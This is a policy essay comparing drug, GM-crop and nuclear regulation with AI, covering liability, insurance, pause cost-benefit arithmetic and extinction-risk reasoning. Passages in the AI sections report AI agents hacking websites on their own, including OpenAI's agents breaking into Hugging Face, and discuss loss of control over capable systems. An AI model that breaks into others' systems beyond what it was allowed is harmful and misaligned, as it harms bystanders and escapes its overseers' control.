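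An approval rule forces somebody to run the trial. A company selling a drug on reputation has little reason to pay for a study that might show the drug is useless, and a rival has little reason to pay for a study whose results everyone can use. Peltzman considered whether FDA approval was a public good that would raise demand for new drugs. His data pointed the other way, since the average share of prescriptions that new drugs captured in their categories fell from 10.7% to 6.4%. He also found that sales of older drugs did not speed up. But sales don't measure the full value of trust, because a doctor who writes the same number of prescriptions but more often picks a drug that works has still gained something.

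Peltzman's price-and-sales analysis also does not cover safety. Seidman reports that Peltzman studied safety in a longer work and cautiously concluded that the amendments had so far produced no significant gains in safety and had not blocked or delayed any extraordinary medical advance. On this evidence, the law sharply reduced the number of new drugs, but its net effect on health is much less certain. The delays of the late 1960s are the strongest grounds for calling drug approval overregulated, and the principle that companies should test whether drugs work is the weakest.

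### How engineered crops win approval

Regulators of engineered crops typically approve a particular insertion of new genes into a plant, called an "event". If a company inserts the same gene into the same species again and it lands elsewhere in the genome, that is a new event and needs its own application. The company must show where the gene went, compare the crop's composition with that of its conventional parent, test for toxins and allergens, and run field trials to look for effects on other plants and insects. It usually has to do this in every country that will grow the crop and in many that will import it.

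Most countries have no comparable requirements for crops bred by older methods. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, call the extra rules overregulation. They cite studies in which genetic engineering disturbed plants less than conventional breeding did, and reviews that found no evidence of harm to human health. Their argument holds even if some engineered crops could be dangerous, as long as the breeding method is a poor guide to the danger.

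A 2011 survey for the industry by the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the cost of bringing one engineered trait to market at about $136 million, spread over 13 years. About $35 million of that went on regulatory tests and registration. The other three-quarters would remain without the rules, although the delays they cause make that spending more expensive. A seed company can recover $35 million from maize or soya, but a public laboratory working on cassava for poor farmers often can't, which is one reason large firms and a few major crops dominate the business.

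The European Union approved no new engineered crops between late 1998 and May 2004, although no one had proved that they caused harm. In June 1999 five member states declared that they would block approvals until the EU had new rules on labelling and tracing. No law prohibited the crops, but applications stalled. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay but did not rule on whether the crops were safe. Approvals for import resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow almost no engineered crops.

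The halt also partly supports the case for approval rules. It came soon after the British government had wrongly assured people that beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease was safe to eat. Europeans so had recent reason to doubt what officials told them about food, and a more trusted regulator might have got the crops approved sooner.

### Golden Rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Scientists made Golden Rice by inserting two genes that restart production in the grain and turn it yellow. They had a prototype in 1999. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Wesseler and Zilberman estimated what India lost by not introducing the rice between 2002 and 2012.

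They calculated the loss from an earlier forecast, not by observing people who ate the rice. That forecast put the burden of the deficiency in India at about 2.3 million years of healthy life a year, counting both early deaths and time spent ill or disabled. They used its pessimistic case and assumed that farmers would take up the rice gradually. With later years discounted at 3% a year, introducing the rice in India in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million healthy years over all future years, while introducing it in 2012 would have saved 4.14 million. They estimate the loss as the difference, about 1.4 million healthy years.

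They then asked how large a cost the Indian government must have feared if it was willing to give that up. In their model the government can approve the rice now or wait for information about the feared harm. Approving now is better only if the feared cost is less than

V × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

where V is the expected net gain of $2.76 billion, μ is the discount rate of about 0.03, h is the yearly rate at which the information arrives, and q is the chance that the fear turns out to be groundless. They set h at 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years, and q at 0.5. The threshold comes out at about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over ten years, and they read this as a measure of the opposition's economic power. It doesn't measure anything campaigners spent or did. It is what a government must have feared if it was otherwise maximising welfare, and governments delay things for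 duller reasons.

The weakest part of the estimate is its starting date. Wesseler and Zilberman assume that Golden Rice was available from 2002 and that regulation was the main obstacle. But the weakest form of the rice contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and developers did not publish the best lines, with up to 35 micrograms, until 2005. In trials that the International Rice Research Institute reported in 2014, Golden Rice yielded less than farmers' usual varieties. Developers did not apply anywhere for approval to sell or grow it until the second half of the 2010s, so regulators could not have rejected such an application during the decade the estimate covers.

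Greenpeace's best-known objection to Golden Rice was that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of it a day to get enough vitamin A. If the body makes one microgram of vitamin A from 12 of beta-carotene, 3 kg of the early rice, which had 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, gives 400 micrograms of vitamin A, about what a toddler needs. At 35 micrograms per gram, roughly 140 g would be enough. Wesseler and Zilberman correctly reply that children get some vitamin A from other foods, but the objection was still closest to being right about the early rice, which their estimate assumes was ready.

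Greenpeace also argued that cheaper remedies existed and that the rice was a ploy to introduce other engineered crops. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that supplements and fortified foods had been available for years without solving the problem. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants only those remedies, but it doesn't show how much the rice would have added to them. The estimate also assumes that the burden of deficiency stayed constant for the whole decade.

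Defenders of the estimate can say that regulation slowed the work long before anyone applied for approval. Regulators preferred developers to remove the antibiotic-resistance genes they used as markers, which took time. The project also partnered with the seed company Syngenta in 2000, partly for its skill in preparing applications. Regulation therefore caused some of the ten-year delay, though nobody has shown how much. In the model behind the estimate, a delay of d years loses a share 1 − e^(−μd) of the total benefit, so if regulation caused only three of the ten years, India would have lost about 470,000 healthy years to it instead of 1.4 million. That would still be a very large loss from delaying a crop with no demonstrated harm.

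Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* repeated the full estimate of 1.4 million and described the rice as ready except for regulatory approval. The estimate doesn't justify that much blame because, as in Peltzman's study of drugs, economists predicted what would have happened without the obstacle and blamed the obstacle for the entire difference between that prediction and what happened.

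In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing of Golden Rice. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals, citing a lack of scientific certainty, revoked the permit and ordered growing to stop until the government showed that the crop was safe and met all legal requirements. The court's reasoning relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. Wesseler and Zilberman consider the strong form of this principle inconsistent, because it could equally forbid a government to withhold the rice. The court had to weigh an unproven risk from the crop against the known harm of vitamin A deficiency, and under the principle only the first counts as a reason for caution.

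### Three gatekeepers

The benefits and harms of the rules on medicines fell largely on the same group, patients, but many of the people harmed by the rules on nuclear power and engineered crops lived far from those the rules protected.

| | Nuclear power (US) | Medicines (US) | Engineered crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could refuse** | The federal nuclear regulator, for decades once before construction and again before operation | The FDA, before human trials and again before sale | Regulators in each growing or importing country, member governments in the EU, and courts |
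| **What applicants had to prove** | That the plant met safety rules, which could change during construction | Since 1938, that the drug was safe; since 1962, also that it worked | That each event was safe for people, animals and the environment |
| **Whom the rules protected** | Workers and people living near plants | Patients and trial subjects | Consumers, other farmers and wildlife |
| **Who lost** | Electricity customers and people who breathed smoke from coal plants | Patients who needed drugs that came late or never | Farmers, public laboratories and, on the Golden Rice estimate, children short of vitamin A |

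## Who bears the risk, and did they agree to it?

Whether strict rules make sense for a technology can depend on who would get hurt. A patient who reacts badly to a drug took it hoping to benefit, but a hospital whose computers are attacked by an AI system may never have used that system. If this difference matters, we can learn little from the history of medicines about AI rules that protect bystanders.

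### Why harm to bystanders is different

If customers can tell how dangerous a product is, they can buy something else, which gives the company a reason to make it safer even if no law requires it. Bystanders have no such influence because they were not buying the product. Economists call the harm they suffer an *externality*, a cost that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies whose products harm their own buyers already face market pressure as well as the threat of lawsuits. He expects companies to take too little care mainly in preventing catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders.

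Courts can correct this by making the company pay, but only if it has the money. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth its cost to society. But a company with $5 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the measure saves it only $25 million a year in expected damages, and the company has no financial reason to adopt it. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*.

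The ethical argument is that harm to a patient who decided the risk was worth taking differs from equal harm to a bystander who was never asked. The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed comparing the risks people impose on each other. Drivers endanger each other about equally, but a reactor's neighbours pose no comparable risk to its owner. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies this idea to AI and favours *strict liability*, under which whoever creates the one-sided risk pays for the harm even if they were careful.

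Consent can't be an absolute requirement, because if every bystander had a veto, nobody could drive a car or build a factory. In practice governments consent on the public's behalf, and people argue about who benefits and who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

### Patients and shoppers

Patients take most of a drug's risk and get most of its benefit, with important exceptions. Thalidomide did its worst harm to children in the womb, who had not agreed to the risk. The disaster that led to the 1962 drug law therefore partly involved harm to third parties, although the law's largest new requirement, proof that drugs work, mainly protects the people who take them. Antibiotics also put others at risk, because each course of treatment gives resistant bacteria an advantage, and those bacteria can spread to people who never took the drug. Vaccines, by contrast, often protect people who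 were not vaccinated.

Third-party risk is a good reason to restrict antibiotics but not headache pills. It is an especially poor reason to keep an experimental drug from a dying adult who understands the danger, as AIDS protesters pointed out in 1988.

The first engineered crops to spread widely were mostly soya, maize and cotton that tolerated weedkiller or resisted insects. Farmers got easier weed control or lost less to pests, and seed companies earned money from the seed. Shoppers got food that looked and tasted the same and was at most slightly cheaper. Some scholars think this explains the opposition to the crops, because even a tiny risk seems not worth taking to someone who sees no benefit. It would also explain why Europeans who rejected engineered food accepted insulin from engineered bacteria. Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't show that the crops were dangerous.

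Labels let shoppers refuse engineered food without a ban, so they address consent with less risk of wrongly rejecting a crop. They don't help a neighbouring farmer who doesn't want pollen from engineered crops. Golden Rice is unusual because the children who would eat it are the ones who stand to benefit.

### Reactors and the Price-Anderson cap

People near a reactor may get jobs from it, but customers far away get the same electricity with much less danger. Fallout can also cross borders, as it did from Chernobyl in 1986, and reach people whose governments had no say in licensing the plant.

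Congress settled who would pay for an American accident in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, because utilities and reactor suppliers wanted a limit on their losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the present system. A plant's owner takes on all liability for radiation damage to the public, and after a severe release it must give up most of its legal defences. The money comes in two layers:

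1. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion altogether.

A 5% surcharge on the second layer can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress would decide whether victims get more. Owners pay the second layer in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting all of it would take nearly seven years.

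Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage, according to media reports. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Americans can't insure themselves against damage above that limit, because all US property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

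Critics call the cap a subsidy. The amount it saves the industry depends on how likely a very large accident is. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $90 billion accident, the cap saves the industry about $740,000 a year for that reactor, which is trivial. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the saving is about $74 million a year, or roughly $9 for each megawatt-hour that a large reactor produces.

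Supporters reply that a limited payment that victims can count on is better than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt utility. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had money available by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area around Three Mile Island. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

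The liability cap complicates the claim that government crushed the nuclear industry, since the same government relieved it of part of the cost of its worst accidents. But coal plants pay for even less of the harm they do. At the rate of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour that Heninger uses, a coal plant with the output of one large reactor kills about 200 people a year, and its owner doesn't usually compensate their families. The objection to imposing risk on third parties therefore applies more strongly to coal than to nuclear power.

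Foreign victims have much weaker protection. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026), the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability lets a country limit an operator's liability to as little as $5 million at the 1963 value of gold. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the Paris Convention's higher minimums as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from member states jointly. Together they equal about 2% of the reported damage from Fukushima.

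### Who gains from AI, and who is exposed

Developers, investors and users get most of the direct gains from frontier AI. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The company has lost money every year since its founding in 2021, so investors have in effect paid for part of what its users get. People who never use AI may gain too, for instance if it helps discover a medicine they need.

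The risks fall on three groups:

- **Users** may get bad legal advice or faulty code. Most of them chose the product and can switch to another, though children can't consent in the same way.
- **Bystanders** may suffer a cyberattack, or an outbreak that somebody started with a model's help. Sometimes no malicious user is involved: OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agents broke into Hugging Face.
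- **Everyone** would be exposed if people lost control of a very capable system, or if a pandemic spread worldwide. Users of AI would suffer along with everybody else, and nobody could opt out.

Anthropic's share offering shows how unevenly people get the chance to consent. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can decline to buy the shares, but they would still be exposed to those risks, like everyone else.

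### Can lawsuits make developers pay?

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better. Asked about AI systems that hack websites, Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, said, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*).

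Lawsuits don't delay a product the way approval regulation does. A company may still hold back a good product for fear of being sued, but it makes that decision itself and can reverse it quickly.

But current US law may not do what Clayton says. The main hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that courts also have few precedents for dividing blame between the developer and the business that uses the model. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says one large provider's contracts make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such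 a contract doesn't bind a victim who never signed it, but it could leave the final bill with a small firm that can't pay.

Members of Congress have proposed two kinds of liability for AI developers. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let victims sue on either basis and would stop companies from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability.

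Under a reasonable-care standard, a developer that took every sensible precaution owes nothing, and the bystanders it harmed bear the loss. Juries would also have to decide what reasonable care means for systems that their own developers don't fully understand. Under strict liability, the developer bears whatever risk remains, so it has to consider whether to release the model at all, as well as how carefully. The ethical argument favours strict liability, because the bystanders gained nothing from the developer's decision, however careful it was.

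The strongest objection to strict liability is about misuse. A developer that had to pay for every crime its users committed would probably restrict honest users too. It might also stop publishing open-weight models, since it can't supervise people who run copies on their own machines.

Officials may also have to give up some penalties in exchange for information. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This trade could be sensible if it covers only government penalties and victims can still sue.

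### Insurance and the nuclear model

Even a perfect liability law is useless if the developer can't pay. Trout considers damages of $20 billion, which he thinks is the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are extremely unlikely to fail to pay that much, but he is less confident about smaller developers. When he wrote, investors valued Anthropic at around $60 billion, and they now expect its value to exceed $1 trillion. That makes Anthropic look much more able to pay, but a valuation isn't cash, and a catastrophe caused by its own models would probably destroy much of that value just as the claims arrived.

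Insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI losses. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard insurance policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for losses arising from generative AI, according to Jones Day (2026). A lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that more and more insurers are filing with state regulators to use such exclusions. Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic incident.

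American insurers exclude nuclear accidents too, but only because the Price-Anderson Act set up a separate fund to pay the victims. AI has no comparable fund. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks, since ordinary policies also exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure.

Trout wants to copy the nuclear liability system for AI. Developers would have strict liability for a defined class of catastrophic or nearly catastrophic events, up to a cap, and their customers and suppliers would have none. Developers would also have to buy insurance, ideally from one specialised insurer that they owned jointly. Because the insurer would lose money in an accident, it would have reason to inspect developers, study how accidents happen and demand precautions. Trout points out that nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. He works for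 an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

The nuclear model has three weaknesses when applied to AI:

- **The pool is small.** Ninety-five reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident. If five AI developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion.
- **The cause may be unclear.** Investigators can trace radiation to a plant, but a computer virus may not reveal which model helped to write it, or who was running it.
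- **The insurer could become a regulator.** If the law requires cover and the only insurer refuses to sell it, the developer can't operate. The insurer would then have the same reasons as an FDA official to fear a false approval more than a false rejection, since it pays for accidents and gets only the premium from successes.

Nobody can insure against human extinction, because no one would be left to receive a payout. Trout suggests that the government could still charge developers a premium for that risk and spend the money on safety. The premium would amount to a tax on dangerous activity, and an official would have to estimate a risk about which experts disagree enormously.

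### Does consent separate AI from the earlier cases?

Rules can also harm people who never agreed to them. A patient who dies waiting for a drug's approval did not consent to the delay, and neither did the people who breathed coal smoke because utilities had cancelled reactors. Defenders of strict rules can reply that a company actively endangers bystanders while a regulator that delays a drug only fails to help, but the regulator also forbids a willing company to sell to a willing patient. The reply is weaker still for nuclear power, because coal smoke itself harms third parties. When both choices endanger people who never agreed, consent can't tell us which to prefer, so we have to compare the size of the harms.

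Blocking an AI model might prevent a cyberattack, but it might also deny a hospital's security staff the tool that would have found a weakness before an attacker did. Whether or not the model is blocked, the hospital's patients would bear a risk they had not agreed to.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting what AI companies may release burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, including everyone who would have used the model for good purposes. One of their examples is a 1995 Senate bill that followed the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

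This is a good objection to rules against misuse, where a criminal uses the developer's model to harm the victim. It is much weaker when an AI agent attacks somebody without being told to, because the developer is then the closest thing to a culprit. Societies also accept some burdens on innocent users. People who would never abuse opioids, for example, still need a prescription for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They propose helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security holes, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They count it as an advantage that this imposes no costs on AI companies. But for third parties this is a drawback, because hospitals and taxpayers would pay for protection against a danger that other people profit from. A levy on developers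 would fix this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect open-weight models to match the best closed ones within months, so they could fairly reply that hospitals need better defences anyway.

### Which rules the difference supports

Third-party risk is a strong reason to make developers pay for harm to outsiders, through strict liability and compulsory insurance, and to make them notify victims promptly. It also supports safety tests for specific dangers to outsiders, such as a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack or help make a pathogen. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer's involvement, so some of these precautions have to apply before release. The case for approval regulation is strongest where money could not repair the harm, because the victims would be dead or the developer bankrupt. But it also depends on how likely that harm is, which we can't learn from whether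 people agreed to the risk.

Risk to third parties does not justify requiring a licence to protect adult users from poor advice or unreliable software. Clear information, competition and ordinary lawsuits already give companies reasons to avoid those harms. Third-party risk is also a poor reason to put every AI model under the same rules, since a small model that summarises documents can do little harm to outsiders. Children need separate treatment, and Blackburn's draft includes a duty of care for chatbots.

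Even a well-designed national law can't obtain the consent of everyone exposed to the risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November 2026 elections. Congress can claim to act for those voters, but a cyberattack or pandemic could just as easily reach people abroad, who have no vote in American elections and no treaty like the nuclear conventions to compensate them.

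## Does a chance of global catastrophe change the arithmetic?

Economists have worked out how to weigh the harm of too much caution against the harm of too little in regulating medicines. Even a terrible drug harms a limited number of people, and doctors can stop prescribing it. But some people fear that a future AI system could kill everyone. Even a small probability of that loss can outweigh enormous benefits, and whether it does depends heavily on how people do the calculation.

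### Setting the threshold for a drug

Researchers usually design drug trials so that a useless drug has only a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whether the disease is mild or fatal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) describe the method in the working paper that became the article. They assume that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects. A false approval exposes patients to the side effects, and a false rejection leaves them with the disease. They score the harm to each patient from 0 to 1, using American data on death and disability. They score side effects at 0.07 for every drug, pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and prostate cancer at 0.05. They also count the harm done during the trial, when some patients take the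 drug even if it is useless and everyone else waits for it even if it works. They choose the threshold and the size of trial that minimise the total expected harm, assuming even odds beforehand that the drug works.

Once the trial is over, their method amounts to approving the drug if

p × c₂ > (1 − p) × c₁

where p is the chance, given the trial results, that the drug works, c₂ is the harm score of the disease and c₁ is the harm score of the side effects. A regulator following this rule would approve a pancreatic cancer drug with only a 9% chance of working, because the patients have so little to lose. A prostate cancer drug would need a chance of about 58%.

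In the published article, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer gives a useless drug a 23.9–27.8% chance of passing, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer the chance is 1.2–1.5%, which is stricter than usual. By these numbers, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. The results depend on the assumed even odds and on giving every drug the same side effects, which is crude for cancer drugs. According to *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the FDA still prefers to start from a fixed error rate, and the first approach to designing a trial in its draft guidance is to control the rate of false approvals.

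For diseases with more than about 200,000 patients, the number of patients hardly affects the best threshold for approval. Ten times as many patients makes a false approval and a false rejection both ten times as bad, so the number cancels out. It might not cancel out for a technology that could kill everyone. A false approval would kill even people who had nothing to gain from the technology and prevent all later generations from being born, while a false rejection would usually mean losing some years of benefits.

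### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would delay frontier AI by five years, and count one year of AI's benefits as one unit. The delay costs 5 units. If it lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would cost D units, the delay is worthwhile when

Δp × D > 5

If the disaster would cost 100 units, the delay has to cut its probability by more than 5 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 5%. If the disaster would cost 10,000 units, a cut of more than 0.05 percentage points is enough. These numbers are illustrative, but two people who agree about the probability of a disaster could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how bad it would be, and therefore about whether to delay.

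The formula depends on how much a delay reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is, so a 20% chance of disaster is no reason for a delay that would leave the chance at 20%. The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a five-year pause would clearly be good if it cut the risk from 5% to 4%, even though some people would die preventable deaths during the pause. In the units above, that is true if the disaster would be worse than losing 500 years of AI's benefits. Someone who counts future generations will probably think it would be, but someone who counts only people now alive may not.

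High stakes don't always favour strict rules, because a pause could raise the risk if careful developers obeyed it and careless ones didn't. If a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, raising its probability by 0.05 percentage points would do as much expected harm as losing the five years of benefits. The worse the possible disaster, the more it matters whether a rule makes it less likely, compared with the rule's economic cost.

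Nobody has a good estimate of how much a delay would lower the risk. Alexander gives a related figure in *My AI Opinions*. He estimates that the chance of disaster is 20 percentage points lower with a company that gives an excellent safety team plenty of computing power and years to work than with one that rushes a mediocre team and treats it as an afterthought. A delay that achieved that full reduction would be worthwhile if the disaster did more than 25 units of harm. But a law can more easily give companies years to work than make them use those years well.

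The value of a pause also depends on its timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates what a month's pause is worth at different points in a period of rapid AI progress. In its main scenario, a month at the start lowers the cumulative hazard (the risk added up over time) by 0.117, which makes the chance of survival about 12% higher than without the pause. If developers use the month to move computing power into safety research, the reduction is 0.255. The value falls steadily and becomes negative after about 16 months, because the models already in use are dangerous by then and little risk remains for research to prevent. These figures come from an assumed scenario, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger could end up pausing when a pause helps least or even adds to the risk.

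A delay planned for five years could also last longer. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett points out that bans on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes may never end, and he sees a considerable chance that a pause in AI would become permanent in practice. Suppose that chance is 20% and permanently losing AI would do 50 units of harm. The expected harm from the delay then rises from 5 units to 14. If the disaster would do 100 units of harm, the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay rises from 5 percentage points to 14. If the disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, the required reduction is still only 0.14 percentage points.

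### Alexander's betting argument

Alexander's main reason for treating AI differently from nuclear power comes from gambling. Suppose you have $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin flip at even odds, and you guess right 75% of the time. Every dollar you bet becomes $1.50 on average, so betting everything every day gives you the highest average. After five days you would have about $7,600 on average, but that average combines a 24% chance of having $32,000 with a 76% chance of having nothing. After 50 days, the chance that you still have any money is less than one in a million.

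The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for choosing how much to bet so that your money grows as fast as possible in the long run. If you bet a fraction f of your money, winning multiplies it by 1 + f and losing multiplies it by 1 − f. With a probability p of winning, the average growth rate per bet is

G(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1. With a 75% chance of winning, the best bet is half your money each time, and your money will typically grow by about 14% a day. If you bet everything, the second term becomes minus infinity, because one loss leaves you with nothing.

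Alexander thinks society should keep betting on new technology as long as it can recover from its losses, as it did after leaded petrol and thalidomide. He thinks expanding nuclear power as fast as possible might have caused one or two more disasters like Chernobyl, while saving tens of thousands of people a year from air pollution. A technology that could destroy the world is different because society stakes everything on it, and he would not do that even at good odds.

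He illustrates this with ten technologies, each with an even chance of going well or badly. If they are like nuclear power, a few people die in accidents and everybody else lives in safety and abundance. If a bad outcome from any one of them would destroy the world, humanity survives only if all ten go well, and the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

The 1 in 1,024 chance of survival comes almost entirely from assuming a 50% chance of disaster each time. With a 10% chance, humanity has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten gambles, and with a 1% chance it has about 90%. In 2023 Alexander put the danger from AI at about 20%, which gives 11%. People who put it at one in a million can accept his reasoning and still see no reason for strict rules. The betting argument doesn't establish which of these probabilities is credible.

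The calculation also assumes that the ten gambles are independent. They may not be, because all ten could depend on one uncertain fact, such as whether people can reliably control systems more intelligent than themselves. In the extreme case, that fact alone decides every outcome, so a society that survives the first gamble will survive the rest. At 50% each, the chance of surviving all ten is then 50%, rather than 1 in 1,024.

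Another objection is that developers can build AI gradually, by training a slightly more capable model, seeing how it behaves, and going further if nothing goes wrong. The Kelly criterion favors many small bets over one large one, so it arguably supports gradual development more than a ban. This is a good objection if a failure at one step is visible and small enough to recover from. But if a dangerous system behaved well until it was widespread, as Alexander fears, every step would seem safe until one caused a catastrophe.

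His later estimates suggest that he thinks this is a real possibility but far from certain. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that, before AI can no longer be stopped, there will be a "warning shot", a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened them about terrorism. Developing AI in steps is therefore safer than a single leap, but by his estimate it has only an even chance of producing such a warning. Someone also has to check each step before the next one. Companies could do that voluntarily, but a government could require it, so the objection is stronger against a ban than against compulsory testing.

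### When a tiny probability could justify any rule

Taken literally, the Kelly criterion forbids staking everything on any bet that isn't certain to win. Every technology carries some tiny risk of destroying the world, as Alexander concedes when he says the first vaccination might conceivably have created a germ that killed everybody. He doesn't conclude that nobody should have tried vaccination, so he needs some probability below which a risk no longer counts, and the Kelly criterion can't provide one.

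The break-even formula has the same weakness. If someone puts the loss from extinction at 10 trillion units because it would prevent trillions of future lives, then a five-year delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk by only 1 part in 2 trillion. Nobody could measure so small an effect. An opponent could just as easily claim that AI has a 1 in 2 trillion chance of preventing some other catastrophe, and the result would then depend on whose invented number was slightly larger.

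Narayanan and Kapoor see no sound basis for such estimates and would avoid the problem by refusing to act on them. They argue that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities, although he admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

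Tokson thinks people can make rough estimates from experience. They can ask how likely it is that someone will build AI more capable than humans, that such a system would have goals people don't want, and that humanity would then die out. For the last, he suggests looking at what happened to animals when a more capable species arrived. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an overall estimate. The method at least shows where people disagree, but it magnifies errors. If each guess is twice as high as it should be, the final estimate is eight times too high.

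When there is a real chance of catastrophe but no reliable estimate of its probability, he recommends *maximin*, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. He limits this to "nontrivial" risks, which excludes a 1 in 2 trillion chance. The limit is sensible, but regulators need a rough probability to apply it. Maximin also can't choose between two policies if extinction is the worst outcome of both. That could be true here if, without advanced AI, humanity might die out in a pandemic that AI would have stopped.

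### The risks of having no AI

The betting argument treats refusing AI as a safe option, but Alexander doesn't believe it is. In a 2023 passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, but a more than 50% chance that without AI humanity would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He was thinking of engineered germs, economic stagnation, spreading authoritarian rule and falling birth rates. He expected technology to overcome such problems before they became critical, but the only technology besides AI that he could think of that might do so was genetic enhancement of humans.

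OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once described the choice as either making very advanced AI go well or waiting for an asteroid to hit. Others fear what enforcing a lasting ban would require. Barnett thinks it would probably take a worldwide police state, and the researcher Nora Belrose argues that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

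AI Impacts replies that none of the dangers Alexander lists is close to a 50% chance of ruin. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered germs and about 1 in a million from asteroids. It also doubts that AI would reduce the danger from germs, since a more capable system might help attackers as much as defenders. Governments have discouraged research on cooling the planet and on genetically modified humans for years without becoming police states. Most successful cases of such restraint have lasted about 50 years or less, so they are weak evidence about a ban meant to last for centuries.

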